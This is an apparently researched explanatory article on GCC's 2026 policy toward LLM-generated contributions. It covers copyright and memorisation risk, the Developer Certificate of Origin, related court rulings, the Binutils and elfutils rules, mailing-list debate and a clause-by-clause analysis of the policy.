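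It is hard to know how far the results for books apply to code. Popular functions appear in thousands of public projects, so a model's training data may contain more copies of them than of any page of a novel. But programmers solving the same routine problem often write much the same code, so a match isn't always evidence of copying. A patch to a GCC optimiser is quite specialised. The public code most like it is probably GCC's own, which GCC can use, followed by that of other free compilers.

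Some free software has a licence that doesn't allow its code to be copied into GCC. The Linux kernel, for example, is under version 2 of the GPL only, while GCC is under version 3 or later, and the two licences are incompatible. If a model put a distinctive function from the kernel into a GCC patch, GCC would need the owner's permission to keep it. This could be true even of a short function, as the rangeCheck verdict showed. GCC's distributors could be liable even if the contributor had acted in good faith, because infringement in US law doesn't depend on knowing that the code was someone else's.

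### What courts have decided about copied output

Programmers have sued over code reproduced by AI coding tools, though not for copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) concerns OpenAI's Codex and Copilot, which OpenAI developed with GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects. According to the complaint, Copilot learned from billions of lines of code, including all of GitHub's public projects. The programmers gave examples in which it had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim", without their names, copyright notices or licence terms. They also alleged that identical copies would become more common as the model grew, which fits the finding that larger models memorise more of some books.

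They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name and the licence. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them on that claim. It accepted that they faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the case, but reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had this information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

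The judges did not decide whether Copilot's output infringed anyone's copyright, because by the time of the appeal the complaint contained only the DMCA claim and two claims for breach of contract. They also did not consider whether the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. Under the ruling, someone who submits a copied function to GCC without its notices may not violate this part of the DMCA in the western states, but copying the function could still be infringement.

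Claims over AI output survived an early challenge in New York on 15 December 2025, when Judge Stein ruled on the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), the decision confirmed that plaintiffs can bring claims over infringing AI output and over the deliberate removal of copyright information. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, so Ziff Davis still had to prove them.

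The better-known American rulings, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, are about training. As Ahmed and colleagues explain, both courts found that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books, so the rulings give little guidance about a model that does. In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a German court held that memorised text can be an infringing copy both in the output and inside the model. That decision was under appeal in January 2026.

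*Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing the maker of Claude, may produce more American law. The day after the Ninth Circuit's decision, Anthropic told the trial judge that the decision supported throwing out the publishers' DMCA claim. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) gives 21 October as the date for arguments on both sides' requests for judgment.

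All these defendants are companies that build or sell models, so the cases don't test the position of a volunteer who submits a model's output to a free software project, or of the project that publishes it. Ordinary copyright law would apply to both, but it is unclear how a court would treat someone who had never seen the original code. Programmers who independently write the same code don't infringe, but that defence is much weaker if the model was trained on the original, which the contributor usually can't check.

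### What can a contributor truthfully certify?

Every contributor who signs off a patch under the Developer Certificate of Origin faces that uncertainty. The certificate dates from 2004, long before code from language models was a concern. The signer certifies clause (a), (b) or (c), which describe different origins for the code, and also accepts clause (d).

Clause (a) covers a contribution "created in whole or in part by me" that the person has the right to submit under the file's licence. It clearly fits a developer who had a model explain a bug and then wrote the fix herself. If she submits the model's fix unchanged, she can claim to have created it only if writing the prompt counts as creating the fix. That reading is possible because the certificate doesn't use the word "author", but it is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Office's view of prompts.

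A developer who rewrites half of the fix has clearly created it "in part", but she must certify her right to submit all of it. Writing half gives her no rights over a function that the model copied from someone else into the other half. Clause (a) makes no exception if she doesn't know about the copying, because she certifies that she has the right, not just that she believes she does.

Clause (b) is a little less strict. It covers work based on earlier code that, "to the best of my knowledge", has a suitable open-source licence. This suits someone who adapts a function from another free project and can point to its licence. A developer submitting a model's output usually can't identify any earlier work, let alone check its licence, so their statement that they know of no problem gives little assurance.

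The clause works better when she gives the model an existing GCC function and asks for a change. She knows the function's origin and licence, and the clause lets her submit modifications she didn't write entirely herself. But the origin of the new lines is still unknown, and she still needs the right to submit them.

Clause (c) applies when "some other person" has certified the code and given it to the sender, who hasn't changed it. A model isn't a person, so code taken directly from one doesn't qualify. But if a colleague wrongly signs off on a patch written by a model, a developer who receives it can truthfully rely on clause (c) and pass the false certification on to GCC.

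Under clause (d), the contributor accepts that the project will keep a permanent public record of the contribution. Anyone can agree to that, whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

The certificate, read strictly, doesn't cover code that nobody owns. If a model generates a completely new function from a short prompt, the developer arguably didn't create it, nobody could grant an open-source licence for it, and no other person has certified it. The developer therefore can't easily certify the function, even though nobody could sue GCC for using it.

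Someone using an LLM generally can't account for the sources of a function it returns, as a developer can for the output of a tool like GNU's Bison. Bison generates the parser, the part of a compiler that works out the grammatical structure of source code. It builds the parser from the developer's grammar and a template that carries its own licence, with an exception written for this use, and developers distribute the result without difficulty. This difference weakens one possible defence of signing, that programmers have always submitted code that tools wrote for them.

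Some model vendors' terms give users whatever rights the vendor has in the output, which stops the vendor from claiming the code later. But if the model has reproduced another programmer's function, the vendor can't transfer that programmer's rights.

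## From the Binutils rule to GCC's working group, 2025 to June 2026

GNU Binutils applied the wording of the 15-line rule to LLM output nine months before GCC did. Binutils is GCC's companion package. Its assembler turns the low-level code that GCC produces into machine code, and its linker joins the pieces into a program that can run.

### The Binutils policy of October 2025

Since October 2025, Binutils has declined LLM-generated patches because the copyright status of such code is unclear. The policy covers every part of the package, including the documentation and test suites. A digest of GNU development news that LWN carried on 19 October lists the policy among the week's changes.

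The GNU Binutils policy makes an exception for generated code that is not "legally significant". In the original version, *Add a position statement about LLM generated content*, a footnote to that phrase links to the section of GNU's maintainers' guide with the 15-line figure, so the project was clearly borrowing GNU's term. But the policy then gives its own rule of thumb, which allows trivial changes such as spelling corrections and small formatting clean-ups. A Binutils maintainer could therefore cite the policy to either accept or reject a ten-line bug fix written by a model, because the fix falls below GNU's figure but is nothing like a spelling correction.

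Binutils also requires a human to submit every patch, so a bot can't send in even a corrected typo. Its stated reason is that every submission needs either a Developer Certificate of Origin or a copyright assignment, and only humans can sign these. GNU's guide, by contrast, waives the papers for small changes. As the Binutils policy describes it, the threshold only limits how much LLM output a patch may contain and doesn't affect who must sign.

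Developers may still use a model to search for published information or to read text aloud. They may also be able to use one for inspiration, as long as none of its output ends up in the patch.

Binutils at first required contributors to label small generated changes with a "Generated-By:" line that named the model. It wanted a labelling standard to be in place if it ever accepted larger LLM patches. The current text gives the same reason but only encourages the label, so the project can't tell from its records how much generated code it has accepted.

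The policy is broader than its title and applies to any machine-generated contribution whose copyright status is unclear. It avoids the term "AI generated" only because people might misunderstand that term.

elfutils, a separate set of tools for examining compiled programs, adapted the Binutils text after its developers discussed the question in December 2025. The revised proposal, elfutils' *Policy on the Use of LLM-generated Content*, also draws on the rules of the emulator QEMU. It drops the phrase "legally significant". A contribution may include LLM output only if the output consists solely of trivial changes, such as spelling or formatting, or if the model helps with the writing without authoring any of it, as speech-to-text software does. Contributors don't have to disclose either use. The proposal leaves room for a review once the copyright status of LLM output, and its compatibility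 with the DCO, are clearer.

| What the model did | GNU Binutils | elfutils' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in a comment | Accepts it and encourages a label | Accepts it without a label |
| Wrote a ten-line bug fix | Unclear | Refuses it |
| Wrote a 40-line test | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Explained a bug that a person then fixed | Accepts the fix if it contains no LLM output | Accepts the fix if it contains no LLM output |

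A reviewer can apply the elfutils version without knowing any copyright law. GCC later went the other way and kept the legal term.

### Generated code arrives at GCC

GCC had no rule on generated code when it began to receive some. In December 2025 someone used GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to generate a 123-line fix and posted it in a GCC bug report. The fix was about eight times GNU's 15-line figure, and Binutils would have refused such a patch. A generated fix in a bug report can cause trouble even if nobody submits it, because developers read the report to understand the bug. Those who study the generated fix may find it hard to write their own without drawing on it.

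On 14 March 2026 a contributor to gfortran, GCC's Fortran compiler, who signs as Jerry D, asked on the GCC mailing list whether the project had a policy on AI-generated code. He had noticed that LLM services were getting very good at generating bug fixes, although they sometimes added unrelated lines. Jeffrey Law replied that the Steering Committee was trying to work out a good policy. A month later, Richard Earnshaw pointed out that the Linux kernel had adopted one and asked whether GCC had made any progress.

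Jonathan Wakely replied on the GCC mailing list that he and Carlos O'Donell had prepared a draft, and that the committee and the FSF were also working on the question. Like the kernel's rule, the draft started from the position that an LLM can't sign the DCO, and it credited a model with an "Assisted-by" line instead of as a co-author. It was stricter about code than the kernel's rule. Developers could use AI for ideas, testing and other assistance, but GCC would refuse any model-generated code. As Wakely summarised it, the draft had no exemption for small changes, so the "legally significant" test must have entered GCC's plans later, between April and July.

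### Christopher Albert's patches

The first objection came on 17 April from Christopher Albert, a gfortran contributor at Graz University of Technology, who told the list that the draft would forbid a way of working that had already benefited GCC. He had directed AI tools to develop a substantial part of his recent contributions, and in at least some cases the tools had supplied more than ideas. He had reviewed, tested and signed off the patches himself and took responsibility for every line. He did not think he could have fixed so many bugs as well or as quickly without the tools.

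About a week later he posted a list of his commits to GCC's main development branch. According to GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026), a machine-made summary of the mailing list, he wrote that he had some help from LLMs with all of them. GCC Newspaper also reported that other developers couldn't open the link at first, so Albert made the whole repository public in case anyone wanted to see how he worked. One of his smaller contributions, listed in a GCC change log (2026), was a 9 April change to a Fortran test to make it expect a particular error message.

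"Some assistance" could mean that a model explained a bug or wrote the whole fix. The list therefore shows that GCC contained LLM-assisted work before it had a rule about such work, but not how much of the code a model had written.

Albert wanted GCC to judge patches by whether a human took full responsibility for them. He also thought the law was more nuanced than "assistance allowed, generation forbidden". He cited the US Copyright Office's case-by-case approach, Britain's protection for computer-generated works and the European Union's standard, which protects an author's own intellectual creation, the result of free and creative choices. He thought the relevant question was whether a person had enough authorship and control over the final result.

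He was right that some LLM-assisted code can have a human author, but a reviewer who saw only the finished patch couldn't apply his test. His legal argument also covered only ownership, not the risk of copied code.

### Wakely asks about copying

Wakely raised that risk in his reply, asking how the person signing off a patch could attest that the LLM hadn't reproduced something almost word for word from another project. People who write code themselves know that they didn't copy it, but when they use a model they have to trust the output.

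In his answer on the GCC mailing list (2026), Albert relied on a study by GitHub of its coding assistant, Copilot, and did not describe any comparison of his own patches with existing code. GitHub had examined 453,780 suggestions and found 41 genuine cases of training data reproduced verbatim. That is about one suggestion in 11,000, which Albert estimated as roughly one case for every ten weeks of a person's use. Almost all the copies were code that "everybody quotes", such as common headers and standard idioms, which he thought was not original enough for copyright.

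Wakely was not persuaded, writing that the people selling the tool would naturally report that it was fine. He cited the study by Ahmed and colleagues in which commercial models reproduced long stretches of novels. Another developer pointed out on the GCC mailing list that the researchers had told the models to continue the books verbatim. The developer added that GCC should certainly refuse patches from anyone who did that with code, but that it was hard to blame the model.

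Neither study settles the matter. GitHub's study is closer to ordinary programming than the book experiments are, and the company's interest in the result doesn't make it wrong. But all 41 cases were verbatim copies, so the figure leaves out near copies. The assistant in the study was also older than the tools Albert was using, and a tool that writes a whole fix may behave differently from one that suggests the next few lines.

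The rate also matters more to a project than to a single contributor. Suppose a patch incorporates 50 suggestions and each has GitHub's one-in-11,000 chance of being a copy. The contributor then has about one chance in 220 of submitting copied code, and the copy would most likely be harmless boilerplate. A project that accepted a thousand such patches could expect four or five copies, and it would be responsible for any that weren't harmless.

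Albert's second argument was specific to compilers. GCC's code is so specialised that he expected a model, if it copied anything, to copy GCC itself or another free compiler. He thought the only free compilers with an incompatible licence were those under version 2 of the GPL alone, such as the old Open64. If someone found a copied passage in GCC, the project could add an attribution or rewrite it.

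This is plausible for the most specialised parts of an optimiser. But GCC also contains much ordinary code for lists, strings and files, and a model could reproduce such code from any program in its training data, including the Linux kernel. Attribution wouldn't make an incompatible licence compatible. Rewriting the code would solve the problem, but somebody would first have to recognise that it was copied, and GCC might have distributed it for years by then.

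Albert concluded that the risk was very low and that he was willing to take it as the person signing off. Wakely replied that this "doesn't mean the project has to be willing to take it". Albert thanked him and didn't argue further, but said the exchange summed up the conflict GCC had to deal with.

Wakely's argument about the DCO was stronger, since taking responsibility for a statement doesn't make it possible to check the statement. Albert compared the problem to a developer pasting code from elsewhere without checking it, but that developer at least knows there is something to check. Albert did have a number for how often copying happens, which Wakely didn't, and a project might reasonably decide to accept a risk of that size.

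### Trust, disclosure and other places to draw the line

On the GCC mailing list, Richard Biener, another GCC developer, agreed with Albert "to some extent" but wanted at least an Assisted-by line on such patches. He wrote that it was very difficult to trust contributors without a track record in advance to follow the spirit of a "grey" policy. In large areas of GCC, few people know the existing code well, and a model's mistakes can be very convincing. He conceded that unmaintained code is vulnerable to any careless contribution, whether or not AI produced it.

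Albert then admitted that he had not publicly disclosed his use of AI. He had feared that reviewers would reject the patches outright because the policy was unclear or they held strong opinions. He had been more open in private, out of respect for the people who spent time reviewing his work, and he promised to add the Assisted-by line from then on.

Pinski, a GCC developer who opposed all LLM contributions, thought this made things worse. He wrote that GCC should have rejected the patches when Albert sent them, and should reject them now because Albert had hidden how he made them. He pointed to OpenJDK, the project that develops the open-source version of Java, which refuses such contributions because of concerns about safety, security and intellectual property. He also objected that many people have no access to the models, that the models harm the environment and that they mix unknown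 inputs into output of doubtful legality. When Albert wrote that there was no turning back, Pinski replied that turning back was always possible.

Albert's admission suggests that GCC can enforce a ban on LLM output only against people who disclose their use or get caught. He was an established contributor whose patches passed review, and most readers of the public list could not have known how he had made them. He started labelling his work after a colleague asked for labels without threatening to reject it. Pinski's approach would punish concealment, but it would also have confirmed the fear that led Albert to hide his LLM use.

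Jerry D (2026) tried to calm things down. He agreed that an LLM left unsupervised would produce garbage. But he wrote that Albert worked iteratively with his tools, and that several gfortran developers reviewed and tested the results, discussing them by email and on a chat server. Jerry D had started the thread because he hadn't seen enough public discussion.

He also made the legal argument that if a developer prompts a model with GCC's own files, everything it produces is "derived from" GCC's code. That may be true of much of the output, but a model given a GCC file can still reproduce somebody else's function from its training data.

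By 25 April the discussion had turned to practical limits, and GCC Newspaper quotes several proposals. Biener hoped to use LLMs to finish long-neglected transitions, where developers had moved only part of GCC to a new way of doing something. He did not think LLMs were ready to implement new compiler features. Eric Botcazou called this a sensible middle ground and suggested keeping the changes local, so that any mistakes would be local too.

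Botcazou's limit on scope would accept different patches from a copyright threshold based on line count. It would allow 200 generated lines in a part of the compiler that few people use, whereas the threshold would allow ten in an optimiser that serves every language, even though those ten could do more damage.

Thomas Koenig thought that reviewers should take special care with patches containing LLM output. He wasn't sure how to formalise that, but including the prompts was one possibility. Giacomo Tesio, who had warned in 2021 about copyright trolls, reported that his company required every commit with LLM output to include the prompt and the tool's name and version. He wrote that this had, over time, taught its developers what kinds of problems they might overlook. Koenig worried about clutter, and Botcazou insisted that prompts must not replace a proper explanation written for human readers,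 because the jargon of prompting would be obsolete in a few months.

Prompts would also help with the copyright question because they show how much of the expression came from the developer, though they wouldn't show whether the model had copied anything.

Participants in the thread never agreed on what counts as LLM-generated code. One asked why a completion suggested by an LLM should count when one from a simpler plug-in didn't. A developer at AdaCore, a company that works on GCC's Ada compiler, asked whether the proposed definition referred only to LLMs, and Tesio replied that LLMs were the topic of the thread. That reply didn't address the practical difficulty that many editors now complete lines with a language model, and a developer who accepts a suggested variable name may not think of it as using AI.

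### The working group

By then the job belonged to a working group led by Wakely, which the Steering Committee had approved on 24 April. Half of its four members had already drafted a policy refusing generated code. Wakely works at Red Hat, according to heise online's *AI Slop or better code*, and O'Donell, who also joined, writes from a Red Hat address. The other two members were Sudakshina Das and Jason Merrill, who had carried out GCC's change to the DCO in 2021.

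The group's page describes O'Donell as interested in a common AI policy for the whole GNU toolchain, which includes Binutils (GCC, 2026). His participation is one likely route by which Binutils' wording reached GCC.

The page defines the problem as contributors wanting to know whether they can use AI for all or part of their work, and says GCC should tell them. It defines AI broadly, to include small language models as well as large ones. The group was to draft a preliminary policy for the committee to review. It was also to write a detailed assessment with external references, because the reasons for the policy were "as important as the policy itself". The initial assessment was due within three months, by 24 July.

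The group could also recommend issuing a simpler policy immediately and leaving a fuller one to another working group. The page's example of a simpler policy was a statement that assistive technologies based on LLMs are allowed, but by June the members were considering a restrictive stopgap.

By 29 May the group had met to settle how it would work. According to GCC Newspaper's *AI Policy Working Group Met* (2026), the group planned to send recommendations to the committee by the end of June, and its chair would post summaries to the mailing list. The members also discussed a recent email from Richard Stallman about AI policies for GNU projects, but GCC Newspaper does not report what he wrote.

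GCC's working group went ahead with its own policy, but at least one other GNU package waited. Emacs was refusing LLM-generated code as a precaution until the GNU Project decided on a policy for all its packages, according to an Emacs mailing list message that mistermodal reposted in *What is the policy/attitude towards LLM contributions in GNU Emacs?*.

### The stopgap and the exception for tests

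The next public discussion of the policy began with an argument about an offer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 12 June O'Donell told GNU developers that the company was offering free software projects six months of free access to one of its more expensive plans. He thought the tools could be very helpful for reviewing code and for learning. Pinski (2026), in *Nominations for Anthropic’s Claude for Open Source program*, called the message off-topic. Pinski also asked O'Donell to leave the AI working group, saying that promoting one company's product was a conflict of interest.

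Mark Wielaard, who had opposed GCC's move away from copyright assignment, agreed that people shouldn't promote a proprietary model on GNU's mailing lists. He wasn't sure that the email justified removing anyone, but he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict. O'Donell replied that developers should always be able to talk about non-free tools, including how to replace them, and that nobody had to use them. Wielaard answered that discussing such a product was completely different from advertising it.

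O'Donell promised to ask the working group whether it thought he could be impartial. On 20 June he reported that the group had made this its first item of business and had decided that he could stay.

The group was judging one of its own members, which wouldn't reassure anyone who already distrusted it. But there is little sign that Anthropic's offer had softened O'Donell's position. He had helped write the draft that refused generated code, and on 15 June, in the middle of the dispute, he said he would be happy to put "no LLM contributions accepted" in place as a stopgap while the group made a first draft. This suggests that the group didn't yet have a first draft two weeks before it hoped to report.

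Siddhesh Poyarekar supported the idea the next day but preferred "a policy similar to binutils". Such a policy would exempt legally insignificant changes, which O'Donell's four words did not. Poyarekar said other developers also wanted an exception for the test suite. He thought this was probably not a big problem, because GCC had routinely taken tests from its bug tracker without much regard for who owned the copyright.

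That argument relies on existing practice without showing that the practice was legally safe, but it does explain why a strict rule for tests would have been odd. Bug reports often include a short program that triggers the bug, and GCC's developers turn it into a test without asking for copyright paperwork. If GCC accepted tests of uncertain ownership from strangers, it had little reason to refuse model-generated tests on ownership grounds alone. Binutils had nevertheless included its test suites in its ban.

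Myers replied by asking about non-native English speakers who use an LLM to translate their comments. Suppose a developer writes a fix herself, explains it in 20 lines of Hungarian comments and has a model translate them. The English text is LLM output, so a ban on all LLM contributions would exclude her patch, even though she wrote both the code and the original explanation. Binutils' exemption wouldn't obviously help her either, since 20 lines of explanation are more than a spelling correction.

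Six weeks later, the committee announced a policy that combined the two ideas in Poyarekar's message, refusing legally significant LLM contributions but making an exception for test cases. The announcement came five days after the group's three months ended.

The written assessment does not appear to have come with it. At the end of May, the group's page still had only "TODO" under the headings for the assessment and the recommendation, and GCC does not seem to have published either since. The mailing list shows what individual members thought in April and June, but not why the group moved from Wakely and O'Donell's complete refusal to a threshold, or whether the group considered how a rule of thumb for copyright papers would work as a limit on LLM output.

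## The policy of 29 July 2026, clause by clause

GCC's policy is about a page long and gives no reasons for most of its clauses. It begins with how people should treat each other. Because opinions about LLMs are strong and varied, GCC wants developers to presume that everyone is contributing in good faith, and to guide those who haven't yet followed its policies.

The policy sets no penalties. A maintainer who receives an unlabelled LLM patch is supposed to explain the rules to its author, whereas in April Pinski had wanted GCC to reject Christopher Albert's patches because Albert had hidden how he made them. The policy also has no clause about generated code already in the compiler, so it doesn't require anyone to remove Albert's earlier work.

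### "Include" and "derived from"

For the time being, GCC declines legally significant contributions that "include LLM-generated content or are derived from LLM-generated content". A patch includes such content if it contains the model's own text, such as a pasted function, and is derived from it if a person changed the model's text.

Without the words "derived from", a contributor could get around the rule with a few minutes of editing. If a model writes a 40-line function that checks whether two blocks of memory overlap, and a developer edits it until no line matches the original exactly, GCC will still decline the patch because the model chose the structure.

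GCC doesn't give a reason for the clause, but the risk of copied code is a good one. If the model took its function from the Linux kernel, the edited version may still be a copy, and the developer still can't say where it came from. The lack of a copyright owner is a weaker reason. The US Copyright Office accepts that people can own their creative changes to a model's output, so a thorough rewrite might contain a good deal of owned code. GCC still declines such a rewrite, which fits the interpretation in *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* that GCC's main concern is where code comes from and whether GCC can lawfully distribute it, rather than only how good it is.

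The policy doesn't define "derived", but GCC must be using the word in its ordinary sense, that one text came from another. American copyright law has the related concept of a derivative work, one based on an earlier work. That concept mainly protects the owner of the earlier work, however, and a model's output may have no owner.

Whether code is derived from a model's output is a matter of degree. A developer who reads the generated function and then types out much the same thing from memory has probably derived her version from it. If she learns only that the check goes wrong when one block is empty, she has used the model for analysis, which GCC allows. Many cases fall between the two, and only she knows how much she carried over. It is safest to ask the model to explain the bug in words, without writing any code.

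A later clause makes the boundary less clear. It allows developers to use AI for research and debugging as long as the output is not "included" in what they contribute, and it doesn't mention derivation. It could be read to let a developer study a model's suggested fix and write her own version, since her patch would contain none of the model's text. But then the words "derived from" in the main rule would have little effect. The two clauses fit together better if "included" also covers output that somebody has edited.

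The main rule covers all content, not only code. If an LLM writes 40 lines of GCC's manual, GCC will decline them as it would decline 40 lines of an optimiser. The policy's title refers to AI, but the rule itself names only LLMs. The working group's page had defined AI to include small language models as well. It is uncertain whether the rule covers code editors that complete lines with a small model running on the developer's own computer. The rule clearly doesn't cover traditional code generators such as Bison.

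### Which part has to be small?

In the main rule, "legally significant" describes the contribution, not the generated content inside it. Suppose a developer writes a 200-line patch and lets an LLM in her editor complete one three-line loop. Read literally, the rule excludes the whole patch, because the patch is legally significant and includes LLM-generated content. A maintainer could have accepted the three lines if she had sent them by themselves.

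Borisov describes the rule differently, as a limit on "copyright-significant material generated by such tools". On that reading, the 200-line patch is acceptable because the model generated only three of its lines. Binutils words its own exemption this way, applying it to the generated code.

Borisov's reading makes more sense as policy. Surrounding three generated lines with 197 that a person wrote doesn't make the three more likely to be copied or to lack an owner. GCC also allows reviewers to use a model for support. Under the literal reading, if a reviewer passed on a model's suggestion for a better condition in an `if` statement and the author adopted it, the author's whole patch would become unacceptable.

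The literal reading is closer to the text, though, and simpler to apply, because nobody has to work out which lines of a long patch came from the model or whether those lines are significant by themselves. Until GCC clarifies the wording, a developer who wants to be sure should write the loop herself.

### Small changes

GCC's maintainers are "free to accept" legally insignificant contributions generated by an LLM if the contributor has clearly marked them and they meet the usual requirements. A generated one-line fix to an optimiser therefore needs the same testing as any other optimiser patch. lechynte.srht.site points out that even a 14-line patch that complies with the policy may be unwelcome if it reads like the work of a tool.

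The policy doesn't explain this exception either, but it probably follows from the choice of threshold. If GCC refuses LLM output because of copyright, it has little reason to refuse changes too small for copyright to matter. The exception also means maintainers don't have to reject a corrected typo because somebody used an LLM to find it.

"Legally insignificant" depends on more than length. *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* gives mechanical corrections and trivial changes as examples. These are closer to Binutils' rule of thumb than to GNU's 15-line rule, because a ten-line bug fix is often neither mechanical nor trivial. A maintainer could follow either rule without contradicting GCC's text.

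### Test cases of any size

GCC also lets maintainers accept legally significant test cases that an LLM has generated "in whole or in part". The policy calls this an exception but gives no reason for it.

According to lechynte.srht.site, the reason is that removing a bad test later is much easier than removing bad code. Borisov instead says that tests are usually small programs that reproduce a bug or check some behaviour, so GCC can treat them separately from the compiler's own code. In June, Siddhesh Poyarekar had offered a third reason, that GCC already took tests from its bug tracker without worrying much about who owned them.

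The argument about removal is a good one, and it applies to legal problems as well as technical ones. The rest of the compiler doesn't depend on a test, so if somebody discovers that a model copied one from another project, GCC can delete the file the same day. If the copied code is a function in an optimiser, other code may depend on it by then, and somebody would have to write a replacement. Deleting the test wouldn't remove it from past releases, but it would stop further copying.

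Lack of ownership also matters less for tests. A company putting part of GCC into a closed product would want the optimisers, and would gain little from small programs written to crash old versions of the compiler.

A bad test still has to be found before anyone can remove it. Each test records what the compiler should do, such as print a particular error message. If a model gets this wrong and the compiler makes the same mistake, the test will pass, then fail when a developer fixes the compiler. Whoever submits a generated test therefore needs to check the expected result against the rules of the programming language, not only against GCC's current behavior.

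The exception also creates a difficulty with the Developer Certificate of Origin. A 60-line test is too long for GCC's waiver for small changes, so a contributor without a copyright assignment has to sign it off. If a model wrote the whole test from a one-sentence request, signing it off honestly is as hard as it would be for any other generated code. The exception lets maintainers accept the test, but it doesn't excuse the contributor from the sign-off.

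Many patches contain both a fix and a test, because GCC expects bug fixes to include tests. A developer may write the fix and have a model write the test. The most natural reading is that the exception covers the test, and the main rule allows the fix because a human wrote it. It would help reviewers if the developer said which part the model wrote, since a single label on the commit won't show this.

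The exception covers test cases, but GCC's test suite also contains scripts that run the tests and interpret the results. A generated 100-line script such as this is not obviously a test case. It is also harder to remove than a test case, because many tests may depend on it.

### Code from other projects

The third exception is for code that doesn't "primarily belong" to GCC and that GCC imports for convenience or out of necessity. The policy's example is libsanitizer, a library that helps programs detect memory errors while they run.

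GCC's developers copy most of libsanitizer from LLVM, a rival compiler project, and update their copy periodically. Since early 2026, Rudra reports, LLVM has let contributors use any AI tool if they disclose it, can answer questions about their work and take responsibility for it. A 300-line AI-generated function could therefore enter LLVM and arrive in GCC with the next update, even though GCC would have refused it if the same developer had submitted it there directly.

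The wording suggests that GCC made the exception for a practical reason, which is that it doesn't decide what LLVM accepts. To apply its own rule, GCC would have to investigate the origin of every imported change, and then either do without the library or maintain a separate version of it. The legal risk is the same as for any other code GCC distributes, but GCC already relied on other projects to check what they accepted.

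The word "primarily" leaves some doubt about whether the exception covers local changes. If a GCC developer uses a model to write a 30-line change to libsanitizer that LLVM doesn't have, the file still belongs mainly to LLVM, but the new lines don't. The exception's stated purpose is to cover code that GCC imports, so it probably doesn't cover those lines.

### Labels, signatures and the human in charge

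Any contribution of LLM-generated content, whether a three-line fix or a 60-line test, needs an "Assisted-by:" tag in its commit message. Rudra compares the tag to one the Linux kernel adopted earlier in 2026.

GCC doesn't specify what should follow the colon. A contributor could name the model, its version or the program she used to run it. She doesn't have to include her prompts, although Giacomo Tesio's company required its own developers to do so. The tag shows that a model supplied some of the contribution, but not how much or which parts.

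The word "assisted" may also mislead people, because the tag isn't for every kind of assistance. A developer doesn't need it if she discusses a bug with a model for a week and then writes the fix herself, but she does if she accepts two generated lines and writes the rest herself, assuming a maintainer will accept the patch.

Four further rules keep people in charge of each step:

- A human has to submit every contribution, understand the changes and be ready to answer questions about them.
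- A human has to decide whether GCC accepts the contribution.
- Only a human can add the "Signed-off-by:" line that certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin.
- An LLM may not commit code to the project's repository.

The first two apply to all contributions, including those made without AI. A developer who submits a patch without understanding it breaks the same rule whether a colleague or a model wrote it.

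In April, Albert argued that GCC should judge a patch by whether a human took full responsibility for it. GCC adopted something close to this as a requirement, but it will still decline a 100-line generated fix from Albert even if he understands every line, has tested it thoroughly and is willing to answer for it.

The last two rules affect developers who use coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself. An agent may save its changes to the developer's own copy of GCC, since that isn't the project's repository. But Git can add the sign-off line automatically, and an agent that runs Git with that option would be certifying the code in the developer's name. To comply, the developer should turn the option off, read the patch and sign it herself. She also has to send the finished commit to GCC's repository herself, even if the agent could do it from her account.

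### What developers may still do with AI

The policy allows two groups of uses. The first is the use of tools that help people work with their own computers, such as screen readers, text-to-speech programs, direct translation, and help with spelling or grammar. Contributors have to verify what these tools produce.

This clause appears to answer Myers's June question about translated comments. If a developer has a model translate her own Hungarian comments into English and checks the result, the policy doesn't apply to the translation, so she doesn't need an Assisted-by tag for it. The clause doesn't expressly allow translated text in a patch, but Myers was asking about exactly that, and the policy requires output to stay out of contributions only for the second group of uses.

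The translation has to be direct. If the same developer has a model explain her code in 20 lines of English comments, the main rule applies because the model composed the explanation. A reviewer would see no difference between these comments and the translated ones.

The second group of uses consists of research, analysis, debugging, finding and reporting bugs, and reviewing patches. The contribution must not include the model's output from these uses. People also shouldn't send a model's bug report "verbatim without due consideration", and a model may support a human reviewer but not replace one.

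lechynte.srht.site considers the permission to find and report bugs important and easy to miss. It allows a good deal. A developer can set a model to search GCC for mistakes all night, check what it finds in the morning and report the real bugs. She can also attach a generated program that triggers each one, and a maintainer can add that program to the test suite.

The policy is less clear about generated fixes in bug reports, such as the 123-line one posted in December 2025. A bug report isn't a patch, and GCC requires the Assisted-by tag only in commit messages, so the person posting the fix may not have to say that a model wrote it. Another developer might then adapt the fix in good faith and submit a patch that GCC would have declined if anyone had known where the fix came from. The person reporting the bug could prevent this by labeling the fix as generated, or by describing the cause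 of the bug in words instead of including code.

### Some worked cases

GCC's text settles some cases by itself, while others depend on GNU's guide for maintainers or on the judgement of whoever reviews the patch.

| Case | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-line generated fix | A maintainer may accept it with an Assisted-by tag | GCC's text, if 8 lines count as legally insignificant, as they do under GNU's guide |
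| Three unrelated generated fixes of 7 lines each, from one person | Unclear for the third fix | GNU's guide adds them up, but GCC's text has no rule |
| A 300-line mechanical rename by a model | A maintainer may probably accept it with a tag | GNU's guide, which doesn't count regular repeated changes |
| A 60-line generated test | A maintainer may accept it with a tag | GCC's text |
| A human's fix for a bug that an LLM found | Ordinary review, with no tag | GCC's text |
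| An 80-line generated function that a person has rewritten by hand | GCC declines it | GCC's text, though a maintainer may have to judge whether the result still derives from the original |
| A 200-line human patch with three generated lines | GCC declines it on a literal reading | Disputed |

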